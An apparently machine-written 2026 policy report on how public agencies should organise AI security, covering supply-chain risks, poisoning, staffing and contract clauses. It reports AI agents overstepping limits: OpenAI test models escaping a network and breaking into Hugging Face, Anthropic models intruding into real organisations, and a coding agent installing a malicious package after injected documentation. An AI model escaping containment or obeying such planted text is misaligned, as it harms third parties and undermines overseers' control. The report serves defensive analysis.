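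A downloaded model can carry ordinary malware. Some model files can run code when a program opens them, and attackers have used this to take control of the computer opening the file. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) used a security company's database, which listed 16,977 flagged public models by January 2026. A flag means the scanner found a possible threat, not that anyone suffered an attack. An agency can avoid much of this risk by using file formats that hold only numbers and opening unfamiliar models on an isolated machine.

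### Attacks through what a model learns or reads

Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay is still the best-known real case of data poisoning. It learned from its conversations on Twitter, where users sent it large amounts of racist and misogynistic text. It began posting similar messages within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it offline. The users didn't need stolen accounts, and a security office that checked only passwords and patches would have found nothing wrong. Someone who understood how Tay learned could have asked before launch what would happen if thousands of people tried to teach it to post abuse.

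*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, found no public, forensically confirmed case of a backdoor in the weights of a released model. The malicious model files that investigators have confirmed contained ordinary code, which a scanner can look for. Backdoors learned in training are much harder to find, so the lack of confirmed cases is only mild evidence that they are rare.

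Attackers have begun to write text meant to persuade AI models as well as people. NCSC-IE describes a 2025 campaign in which the North Korean Lazarus Group posed as recruiters and gave programmers coding tasks that required malicious packages. In April 2026, the security company ReversingLabs published research on PromptMink, a campaign it attributes to another North Korean group. The documentation for PromptMink's malicious packages seemed designed to persuade AI coding assistants to use them. In one case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading project.

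PromptMink is the clearest of these cases of criminals targeting a language model through what it read. An agency's general office could block this attack by letting AI agents install only approved packages. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) discusses research suggesting that many organisations have no such restriction. One of the researchers said that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth" and that their human supervisors don't question the docs either.

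Attackers have also published malicious agent "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The review of attacks on agents cites a study of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 600. A single attacker was responsible for just over half of them. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The review also mentions an official agent extension that distributed a destructive instruction, which failed to run.

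### Did the year's incidents run through the supply chain?

In an October 2026 CyberScoop commentary, *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, Mario Vuksan of ReversingLabs argues that nearly all of the year's AI agent incidents came through the software supply chain, meaning the packages, model files and other components that developers get from elsewhere. Vuksan discloses that ReversingLabs sells tools for inspecting those components and is a partner in the Nvidia safety platform that the commentary discusses.

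The main example is a July intrusion at Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. OpenAI was testing how well two models could solve hacking challenges, and had weakened their refusals for the test. The models escaped from the test network through an unknown flaw in a server that stored software packages. They used passwords they found exposed online, then uploaded malicious dataset settings to Hugging Face that let them run code on one of its production servers. The campaign involved about 17,600 actions over five days, and no person directed the individual steps.

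Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and found no sign that altered models or datasets had reached the public. This was fortunate for agencies that download models from the site. The case only partly fits Vuksan's claim, because the package server was the way out, but much of the rest of the intrusion relied on exposed passwords and ordinary web flaws.

Other cases fit less well. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations, because a misunderstanding with a partner had left the tests connected to the internet. In one, a model published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In another, a made-up company name happened to match a real website. The models mostly used ordinary weaknesses, and only one of the three incidents involved a public package registry. (Anthropic found a fourth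 incident later.)

| Incidents in 2026 | Number | Supply chain? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 1 | Partly |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | 3 | One of the three |
| Uploads to the RubyGems package registry, which researchers attribute to OpenAI agents | 1 | Yes, though OpenAI says the tasks were harmless |
| PromptMink | 1 | Yes |
| OpenAI models outside the limits of tests by the UK AI Security Institute | 2 | No |
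| OpenAI model outside the limits of a test by Irregular | 1 | No |
| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 1 | No sign of it |
| Agents at US and Canadian government websites | 1 | No |

By this count, the supply chain played a part in four of 11 incidents. Someone could divide the incidents differently, but "nearly all" would still be too strong. Vuksan is right that permission to install a package doesn't show whether the package is safe, so agencies should inspect what their agents download. They also need to control passwords and internet access, and fix web flaws.

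In most of these incidents, the agent was the attacker. PromptMink is the only one in the table where an outsider deliberately attacked an AI system. The other incidents are better evidence about how to contain an agent than about how criminals will attack one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models crossed boundaries that the tests described in words but the network did not enforce. A general security office knows how to enforce a network boundary.

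### What surveys and databases count

Dramatic cases are more likely to make the news, so surveys are a useful check. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with AI, mostly in the United States and Europe. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said they had seen someone or something get round an AI system.

When Grosse and colleagues asked for descriptions, only five of the 24 described attacks on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Another six described data breaches, four ordinary attacks such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

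Some of the five reports, three of evasion and two of poisoning, were unclear. Two of the evasion reports concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job seekers flooded a recruitment system to improve their chances. One poisoning report was vague. In the other, workers who labelled training data delayed or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them.

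The survey shows that evasion and poisoning had happened outside laboratories by 2022, but it can't show how often. Grosse and colleagues recruited many respondents through personal contacts and online groups, and fewer than a third said they knew about attacks on machine learning. People who can't recognize such attacks will probably fail to report some and may mistake accidents for attacks.

Newer databases have more entries but count different things. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* uses a collection of 7,714 "incidents" involving language models, of which 6,639 have a usable label. About 95% of the labelled ones are flaws listed in databases of software vulnerabilities, and many of these may never have hurt anyone. The rest come from a database of harms and controversies that includes discrimination by algorithms, which can happen without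 an attacker.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites an analysis of 500 recorded attacks on AI, which classed 53.6% as attacks on the model, 35.2% as attacks on data and 11.2% as attacks on deployment. The analysis drew on a dataset of AI model vulnerabilities, which might omit cases where someone reached a model with a stolen password. The figures therefore may not contradict the view that attackers prefer ordinary software. The same paper cites another study that found only 89 real-world attack scenarios.

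### Why attacks on models may go unreported

Poisoning triggers no alert, and few of the Irish public bodies in NCSC-IE's survey had monitoring that might reveal it, though only 12 of the 77 people invited replied.

Even ordinary intrusions can go unnoticed. When Anthropic contacted the organisations that its models had broken into, two had not detected the activity. The OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Australian Medicare portal in June, but the agency that runs the portal did not find out until it received an email on 10 September. Those intrusions could at least leave traces in server logs, but poisoned claims are harder to detect because they look like any others.

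An agency that discovers an attack may not tell anyone. Public bodies in different countries have no common duty to report attacks on models. The European Union's NIS2 directive includes incident reporting for essential services, but an agency can report a poisoned model only if it recognises that an attack caused the errors. Several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge in GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which is mainly about AI as a tool for attack and defence.

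A simple calculation shows how misleading the public record could be. Suppose that in one year attackers poison 100 agency models and break into 100 other AI systems with stolen passwords. Agencies notice 5% of the poisonings and publish one in five of those, while they notice 60% of the break-ins and publish half. The public would then expect to hear about

- 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 poisoning
- 100 × 0.60 × 0.5 = 30 break-ins

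In this example, the two kinds of attack are equally common, but poisoning looks 30 times rarer because a smaller share of cases becomes public. If there are 100 poisonings and each has a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. These rates are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

The lack of public reports of poisoning makes a large number of attacks somewhat less likely, because there would certainly be no reports if there were no attacks. Police have traced frauds against face checks after money went missing, and they might uncover poisoning the same way. An agency shouldn't assume that its models are under attack merely because it can't rule it out.

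### Which team would have caught the attacks

| Case | Did attackers use it? | What stopped it or could have | Team best placed to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gov.br and Shanghai face checks | Yes | Police investigations | Specialists to test the liveness check, with the general office checking phones |
| False claims in California | Yes | The supplier's investigators | Fraud investigators |
| EchoLeak | No known use | Microsoft's fix | The supplier or a shared specialist unit |
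| Ray | Yes | Keeping servers off the public internet | General security office |
| Tay | Yes | Microsoft switched it off | Specialists, before launch |
| PromptMink | Yes | A list of approved packages | General security office |

The general office's supporters can point to Ray, LiteLLM, Vercel and the malicious model files, where attackers used familiar methods and familiar controls would have helped. They can add that PromptMink influenced a model but needed permission to install a package. No backdoor has been confirmed in a released model, which also supports their case, though only slightly.

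The face-check frauds support the specialists' view, because the model's input was the easy way for these gangs to get in. Tay and EchoLeak also show that a system can fail even when every user stays within their permissions.

None of the attackers seems to have needed advanced machine learning. A specialist unit that looked only for subtle changes to pixels could miss an attacker wearing a wig. Before an agency puts a face check into service, its testers should try printed photographs, masks, animated pictures and fake documents, and ask the fraud investigators what criminals are already using.

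## Whether agencies have the skills and staff

A general security office can take on AI security only if its staff can learn the work. If an agency sets up a separate AI security unit instead, it needs enough specialists to fill it. Most of the evidence on both points comes from small surveys and interviews, and from audits of US agencies.

### Developers and security officers in 2020

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes interviews at 28 organisations, four of them governmental. At each organisation, the researchers, who all worked at Microsoft, spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing its computers. Sometimes one person did both jobs.

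Many of the security analysts interviewed believed that outsiders had already dealt with attacks on machine-learning models. They assumed that popular libraries from companies such as Google and Facebook had withstood such attacks, as they would expect of those companies' ordinary software. One respondent, whose organisation bought machine learning as a service, expected the supplier to make it robust.

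Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. The three organisations that gave no clear answer were all government bodies, so the 22 include at most one public agency. Six organisations, all of them large or governmental, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

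The sample left out startups, had many organisations in security-sensitive fields, and came mostly from the United States and Europe. The interviews are also old, so they are better evidence of how security staff thought about models before chatbots than of what they know today. For example, Kumar and colleagues asked for a public catalogue of attacks on models, which MITRE's ATLAS database now provides.

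The paper also describes a case in which engineers did learn unfamiliar security work. In 2001 a worm called Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software through a single faulty line of code. The next year Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired its security experts with developers to fix known flaws. This work led to a standard process for writing secure software. Reported vulnerabilities then fell by 45% from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software.

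Other differences between the versions may explain part of the fall, but the case suggests that ordinary engineers can learn a lot when specialists work alongside them. Microsoft's developers had an easier subject, though, because correcting a faulty line of code removes that flaw. Nobody can yet teach an equally dependable way to fix a poisoned model.

### Dividing the work by attack

Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, try to work out which profession should stop which attack. Theirs is a discussion paper with no survey or experiment, so it offers an argument about roles and no data on what staff can do. They divide the attacks on a deployed system like this (the examples are added):

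| Where the attack happens | Example | Who should defend |
|---|---|---|
| The input | An altered photograph | System and software developers |
| Sensors and other devices | A patterned sticker on a camera lens | Staff who deploy and operate the system |
| The communication channel | Someone changes data on its way to the model | Network and IT security |
| The operating system | An intruder on the server | Network and IT security |
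| The model's structure | A backdoor planted before installation | Data scientists |
| Repeated queries that adapt to the answers | Someone searching for a fraud threshold | Data scientists, with network staff |

Network and IT security staff are solely responsible for two of the six. Gupta and Dasgupta consider the backdoor the most worrying attack and think a security analyst can do very little about it. Yet they conclude that attacks on models did not justify much spending beyond standard security practice. Small changes to an image tend to disappear when someone prints and photographs it, and an intruder who controls the network or server can alter the result directly.

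The second reason still holds, but the first doesn't apply to prompt injection. An instruction planted in a letter survives printing and scanning, because the software only has to recognise the words. The paper also leaves out poisoning, on the grounds that it happens before deployment. But an agency that retrains its fraud classifier every month is still training models after the first deployment, and the table lists nobody as responsible for protecting the training data.

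A specialist unit would still have to divide the work this way. Along with people who understand models, it would need people who understand networks and devices, either its own or borrowed from the general office.

### A small test of security students

A more recent paper, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), includes something closer to a test of ability. The study began with a survey of 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni message board. It reports that people with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no significant difference.

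This result is only weak evidence for starting with security staff, who at least think about attackers. In the questionnaire as printed, the item that the researchers used to measure concern is about whether machine learning is essential in today's computing. Unless this is a numbering error, the result isn't about concern. The researchers also ran six comparisons on only 12 people. Three passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and education in machine learning narrowly missed it at 0.056. A common correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold to about 0.008, and only education in privacy passes that.

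Earlier work gives better reason to think that data scientists need training too. Kakkad and colleagues cite a study of 72 people by Boenisch and others, which found that machine-learning practitioners had little awareness of security threats because they put functionality first. Hiring a data scientist therefore doesn't necessarily give an agency an AI security specialist. The 12 professionals also disagreed about whether employers should hire security experts or train machine-learning engineers.

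In the second study, 15 paid Carnegie Mellon students tried two hacking puzzles. Ten specialised in information security and only two had a background in AI. In the first puzzle, they had to feed sentences to a small text classifier until it was at least 80% confident about six test cases. In the second, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot, which learned from its conversations, so that it misread orders for one kind of cookie. They had 15 minutes for each puzzle. Twelve students solved the first and nobody solved the second, although about half thought the time was enough.

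Security students apparently can't learn poisoning in a quarter of an hour, but that is weak evidence of what an experienced analyst could do after a month's training. The puzzle also tested whether students could carry out an attack, while an agency mainly needs people who can recognise one. Machine-learning specialists might have failed too, since there was no separate group of machine-learning students.

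### Twelve replies from Irish public bodies

NCSC-IE wants public bodies to manage AI risks within their existing security processes, and it surveyed them about their readiness. It sent the survey to 77 people and received 12 replies, from eight government departments and four agencies. Nine of the 12 bodies had policies and some basic security controls for AI.

Respondents could name several challenges in using AI securely:

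| Challenge | Respondents, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Data quality | 7 |
| Data protection | 7 |
| Lack of access to staff with the required skills | 6 |
| Keeping pace with developments | 4 |
| Regulatory compliance | 2 |
| Unclear internal policies and governance | 2 |
| Unclear vendor processes | 2 |
| Resistance to change | 1 |
| Budget or resources | 1 |
| Access to infrastructure | 1 |

Six people mentioned skills and only one mentioned budget or resources. If that pattern held more widely, extra money alone wouldn't solve the problem, because agencies would struggle to find people to hire. Nine respondents said they were already working to improve staff's understanding of AI-related security risks, and no more than two considered that understanding adequate.

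They worried mostly about familiar problems. Seven were very concerned about employees using AI tools without permission and six about risks from AI suppliers, but only two about model poisoning. Seven planned to pilot new AI systems within a year, while three planned new security controls. Some may have thought their existing controls were enough.

They asked NCSC-IE for:

- guidance on using AI securely
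- updates on AI security and uses
- help with procurement
- training guidelines
- a checklist of essential controls
- a subgroup on developing and implementing AI
- a list of approved tools

One central body could prepare most of this for everyone, and a general security office could use the checklist and the list of tools immediately. Nobody asked for a team of specialists to test models. But the question was about help from a national centre that mainly gives advice, so the answers don't show that agencies would refuse such a team.

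Twelve replies are too few to show how common any of this is. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, six out of 12 would be compatible with a true share of about 25% to 75%. But people chose whether to answer, so the sample wasn't random. The share of all 77 who had trouble finding skilled staff could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 65 who didn't reply had trouble, to 92%, if all of them did. People who were struggling might have been keener to reply, or too busy to.

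### Posts without people

Audits of the US Defense Department show what can happen after a government decides to create specialist posts. The department calls its effort to make AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI", which is broader than AI security. A central office under its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer writes the policy, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out.

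A 2023 memo authorised 10 Responsible AI posts in the Pentagon's central AI office. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled three of them by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's October audit, adds that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The department had moved the whole office lower in its hierarchy in August 2025. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's Responsible AI plan were incomplete.

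The council meant to connect the central office with the rest of the department also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny. Officials blamed other priorities. Officials from four parts of the department said they ran into problems during this gap that collaboration would have helped with. The council still had no charter setting out its members' duties or how often it should meet. GAO recommended that the department define these and address its staffing needs, and the department agreed.

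The same audit is more encouraging about the services and agencies, whose officials told GAO that one of the first tasks they finished was to name or hire someone to lead on Responsible AI. Naming an existing employee is much easier than hiring a new one, so this doesn't show that the leads had the time or skills for the job. GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI use each, and says the results don't apply to the department as a whole.

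The seven vacancies are better evidence of how the department runs its offices than of the supply of experts. The audit attributes them to a reorganisation and doesn't mention a failed search for candidates. A specialist unit needs qualified applicants, but it also needs protection from reorganisations.

It's also hard to measure a shortage of AI staff without knowing which employees do AI work. In an earlier report, GAO recommended that the Defense Department assign someone to finish defining and identifying its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in 2026. Among civilian agencies, Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of the high-impact uses of AI in the federal inventory, told GAO that it had difficulty hiring and developing an AI workforce and securing sensitive data.

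A November 2026 survey by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) found that many new AI leadership roles in US states lacked staff, funding and authority, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). These roles mainly involve governing AI, and the people in them may not be responsible for defending models.

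The states' general security offices aren't in a strong position to take over. StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026) describes a September report by NASCIO and GDIT, a technology contractor, in which state information chiefs complained of unreliable funding and of fewer resources in smaller jurisdictions. StateTech's *Government CISOs Sound the Alarm on Growing Security Challenges* (2026) also says that state and local security leaders need sustained funding and stronger governance. GDIT sells to governments and a technology seller owns StateTech, so both companies stand to gain from calls for more spending. Still, the two accounts agree with the Irish replies about stretched public bodies.

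### Training the generalists

Mark Gorak, a senior official in the Pentagon's information office, announced in November that AI would become a fundamental training requirement for every cybersecurity role, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*. Gorak said the department was short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000.

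This is a large commitment to the idea that generalists can learn, but the announcement didn't specify what they will learn. A course on using AI to find intruders would not teach anyone to examine a fraud classifier for poisoning. The size of the workforce will also limit the depth of the training. If about 216,000 posts are filled, a one-day course for everyone would take roughly 1,000 working years. A programme on that scale can teach people to recognise a suspicious model and call for help, but it probably can't teach many of them to test one well.

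The department is also changing how it hires. Gorak said that candidates will have to do the job's tasks in a cyber range, a simulated network for practice, and that degrees and years of experience will matter less. That could help an agency find AI security staff, since few applicants will have held an AI security job before. But someone with expertise would first have to design a good test.

GAO's November 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity draws on a multi-day meeting of experts from government, industry and universities. They named the AI skills gap among the organisational obstacles defenders face, alongside cost and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing systems. Two of the report's 16 policy options concern the workforce: keeping up staff's skills in current cybersecurity practices and strengthening their expertise in AI.

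Both options would develop the existing workforce, which fits the general office's view. But the report is mostly about using AI to defend networks, so the experts weren't choosing between a general office and a specialist unit for protecting models. GAO also lists the options without recommending any of them.

Geller (2026), in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, reports that CISA wants generalists for a different job, helping to protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, with limited resources. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," said Nick Andersen, by then its acting director. An agency that can afford only one adviser will often choose someone who can handle many kinds of problem, even if a specialist would handle some of them better.

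CISA lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). In September it had about 250 recruits waiting for security clearances, and the homeland security secretary had promised to refill about 600 jobs. The wait for clearances also affects AI security, because a specialist who has accepted a job may be unable to start for months.

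### The comparison that is missing

These sources show a shortage of skills fairly convincingly, because people in different countries and kinds of organisation describe it. They offer much less evidence on which arrangement copes better, and both are short of people. At the Pentagon, the general cyber workforce lacks about one person in ten, and the Responsible AI office lacked seven in ten. But that office had only 10 posts and was being reorganised, so the figures don't show that specialists are seven times harder to find.

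The shortage of specialists is a stronger argument against putting a unit in every agency than against using specialists at all. If each of the 56 agencies in the federal inventory set up a five-person team, the government would need 280 people. A shared unit of 30 could use the same skills with about a ninth of the staff. None of these studies estimates how many people could do the work, so they don't show whether the government could hire 280.

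A useful study would compare similar agencies with similar AI systems. In one group, trained general staff would protect the models. In a second, a separate unit would do it, and in a third, one specialist would work inside the general office. Testers would attack all of them in the same ways without warning and record how many attacks each team noticed, how long that took, how many false alarms it raised and what it cost. The study would have to last a few years, because a team that does well at first may lose its best people to private companies.

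Asking teams of specialists and teams of trained generalists to find planted backdoors would give a cheaper first answer, but a few dozen models would be too few. If specialists find 60% of the backdoors and generalists find 40%, each group would have to examine about 95 models with backdoors for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With about 20 such models per group, it would probably detect only a much larger gap, such as 80% against 30%. The experiment would also need several teams of each kind, because with only one of each, a single gifted analyst could decide the result.

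An individual agency can run a much smaller version before it decides whom to hire. A data scientist could plant a backdoor in one copy of the fraud classifier, leave another copy clean, and give both to the security office along with the training data. If the staff can't tell which copy is compromised, or don't know what to ask for, the agency needs help with that test. If they choose correctly, they may have been lucky, so the data scientist should ask how they knew.

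## Who can act when a supplier runs the model

An agency can plant a backdoor in its own fraud classifier to test its staff, because it has the training data and the weights. It can't do this with a purchased assistant, because the supplier trains, hosts and updates the model. Whichever office is responsible for AI security is limited to the access the supplier allows.

### Three ways to run a model

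A security team has the most options when the agency trained the model itself, because the team can check suspect training records by retraining the model without them. When a contractor trained the model, the agency can do this only if the contract requires the contractor to hand over the data, code and weights.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but not the training data and code. The agency downloads the weights and runs the model on its own computers. White-box testers can examine the weights, but nobody at the agency can check what data the model was trained on. The agency can keep one version for as long as it likes, though an old version won't gain the resistance to prompt injection that newer models have.

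With a hosted model, the agency sends each request over the internet to the supplier's computers and gets an answer back. It never sees the weights, and the supplier may change the model without changing its name.

| What the agency can do | Model it trained | Open-weight model it runs | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Training data, code and weights | Weights, but not training data | Answers, and any documents the supplier provides |
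| Test | Anything, including retraining without suspect records | Weights and answers, with no limit on queries | Answers, within the supplier's limits |
| Log | Every step | Every request and the model's internal activity | Its own requests, the answers and the actions that follow |
| Freeze | Until it chooses to retrain | Indefinitely | Until the supplier changes or retires the version |
| Switch off | The whole system | The whole system | Its own connection, but not the supplier's copies of its data |

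In all three cases, the agency decides what the model's account may do in the agency's own systems. For a hosted model, most of the rest depends on the contract.

### Testing a hosted model and learning of changes

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other US agencies can use, has a detailed clause on language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own rules, with formal rulemaking to follow, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

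GSA's AI contract clause covers chatbots, agents and office tools that process government data with a language model. It overrides a supplier's standard terms of service where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It doesn't cover a purchased fraud classifier that isn't a language model, so the agency would have to write its own terms.

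Under the clause, the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, ideological content and anything else it chooses. In a blog post for private buyers, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) explains that these tests can cover the system as users have it. This matters for prompt injection because the risk depends as much on the setting as on the model. However, the supplier only has to make "best efforts" to provide the tools for the tests.

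The supplier must also report a change that makes the model's answers worse or weakens its guardrails, within seven days of identifying the change. If a supplier updates an assistant on 1 March and its testers find on 20 March that the new version obeys planted instructions more often, the notice is due on 27 March. By then, an agency that receives 20,000 letters a month has put about 17,000 of them through the weaker model, even though the supplier has kept to the contract.

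Before replacing a model, a supplier must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. That isn't much time for security testing. If an agency tries 300 planted instructions and none succeeds, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would work. An attacker who adapted each attempt to the model would probably succeed more often.

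Many contractors build their product on another company's model and can't control when that company retires it. Such a contractor has five business days to pass on a retirement notice and must make best efforts to provide the new model when it becomes available. Test tools can be withdrawn too. Zava points out that Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude on 30 November 2026, the same day that OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals testing service. An agency that had built its tests on Evals would have needed to rebuild them while choosing a new model.

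### Logs, incidents and training data

If the assistant marks a case as urgent for no clear reason, the agency needs to know which letter the assistant had just read. GSA's clause requires suppliers to provide a summary of the system's intermediate actions, the documents it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The requirement covers only what the system already records, and GSA warns that the summary isn't a faithful explanation of the model's reasoning. The general security office should therefore keep its own record of every command the assistant sends to the case system.

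A supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. But attackers can succeed even when a supplier has followed every term, so an agency should separately require notice of any attack that could affect its data or its model. The agency should also name the office that receives the notice, since a contracting officer may not know whom to alert.

Evidence about training data is harder to get. GSA defines a "fully open" model as one whose developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights, and few agencies' preferred assistants will meet that definition. For other models, an agency can ask where the data came from, who could change it and how the developer looked for poisoning, but it will usually have no way to check the answers.

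GSA's rules for subcontractors don't fill this gap. They apply only to companies that handle government data, in line with an Nvidia executive's comment that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This is a sensible way to protect confidentiality but a weak way to protect integrity, because a developer can publish a model with a backdoor without ever handling the agency's data.

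### The right to leave

The clause lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time. When the contract ends, the supplier must delete the agency's data, along with any fine-tuned weights, search indexes and backups made from it, and document the deletion. If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failure, the supplier is liable for the cost of decommissioning the system only up to 25% of the order's value. On a $2 million order with $700,000 in decommissioning costs, the supplier would owe at most $500,000.

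An agency may also have to stop using a supplier's model for reasons unrelated to security. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the US Defense Department had a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over restrictions on military use of Claude, and that in May it left Anthropic out of new agreements with eight other companies. A right to stop using a model is useful only if caseworkers can do the job without it or the agency has already tested another one.

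### What agencies have been buying

Earlier contracts often lacked such terms. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. Auditors reviewed 44 contracts and agreements, all signed before GSA's clause existed. Most were for services, where the vendor keeps supplying the AI's output. The auditors chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the results don't show how common each problem is.

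To save time, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to get generative AI that would help local communities plan for disasters. It then couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the award. Officials who bought a system for assessing veterans' benefit claims said their department's standard security language was out of date. The General Services Administration (GSA) received a chatbot it hadn't asked for when a vendor added one to building-maintenance software, so it couldn't negotiate security terms for the chatbot beforehand.

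None of the four organisations required staff to record what they learned from AI purchases, although OMB had told agencies to share such knowledge through a GSA website. FEMA officials noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage struggled to distinguish types of dwelling. They told the vendor but didn't document the problem for colleagues who might use the same contract. If staff discovered that a model follows planted instructions, that could go unrecorded in the same way. All four organisations accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons.

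The audit also describes better practice in Maven, a military system for analysing imagery. Officials gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger ones. The early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors to account, so officials added more requirements to later ones.

### Section 1513 and the contractor rules

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Defense Department to make AI security a condition of its contracts. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires. The framework must address insider threats, data poisoning, counterfeit parts, adversarial tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data, as well as staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The standards apply to training data, source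 code and weights as well as the finished model.

The department must then change its contract rules, or take a similar step, to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host its AI to follow the framework. The strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems. Congress also told the department to weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development.

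Section 1513 is closer to the general office's view of AI as software. The framework must extend existing frameworks as far as feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for checking security at defence contractors. Any extra requirements to stop the most capable attackers should suit all the department's software, with specific provisions for highly capable AI where necessary.

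The plan to build on CMMC was soon set back when the department suspended the programme's second phase on 13 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. That phase, due to start on 10 November, included confirmation by outside assessors that contractors complied. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that critics had called the programme too costly for smaller companies and that a task force is reviewing all of it. For now, the department relies on contractors' self-assessments and a limited number of government assessments.

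Section 1513 remains in force despite the suspension, and the department could still write the framework into its contract rules without CMMC. But the suspension removes the most obvious way to check that contractors comply. A company that had unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data could honestly report that it met every requirement, and no outsider would check the claim.

A CMMC assessor might have missed the poisoning anyway, because the programme mainly covers how contractors handle government data. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said "compliance doesn't equal security" and wants continuous checks to replace assessments at a single point in time. Continuous checks would suit AI, since a supplier can change a model the day after an assessment. But Arrington (2026), who used to hold Davies's post, writes in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this is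 the wrong time to loosen the standard.

The department doesn't appear to have published the AI framework by early December 2026. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that Congress set no deadline and asked only for a progress report by 16 June. CMMC began with the defence law for fiscal year 2020 and took until autumn 2025 to complete, so the framework could be years away. The firm thinks the rules may eventually become a standard for the wider market, but a civilian benefits agency gains nothing from them until then.

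### The Senate bill of October 2026

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would give the Defense Department information that buyers of hosted models usually lack. It would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million with the department. According to Vincent, each company would have to disclose its security measures, who can access its models' weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instruction. It would have to report a theft of weights or a similar incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and a vulnerability within seven days of finding that it was material. At least every 90 days, the company would have to certify that its information was still accurate.

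Under these duties, the department would learn much more than a civilian agency does under GSA's clause. It would still depend on companies to find their own problems and report them honestly. The reports would go to the Pentagon, so a benefits agency using the same model would learn of a theft only if someone passed on the warning.

### The duty on suppliers in Europe

European Union law makes suppliers partly responsible for security. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must keep the model and the computers that hold it adequately secure, which includes guarding the weights against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and calls for extensive measures to strengthen cybersecurity and prevent misuse, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

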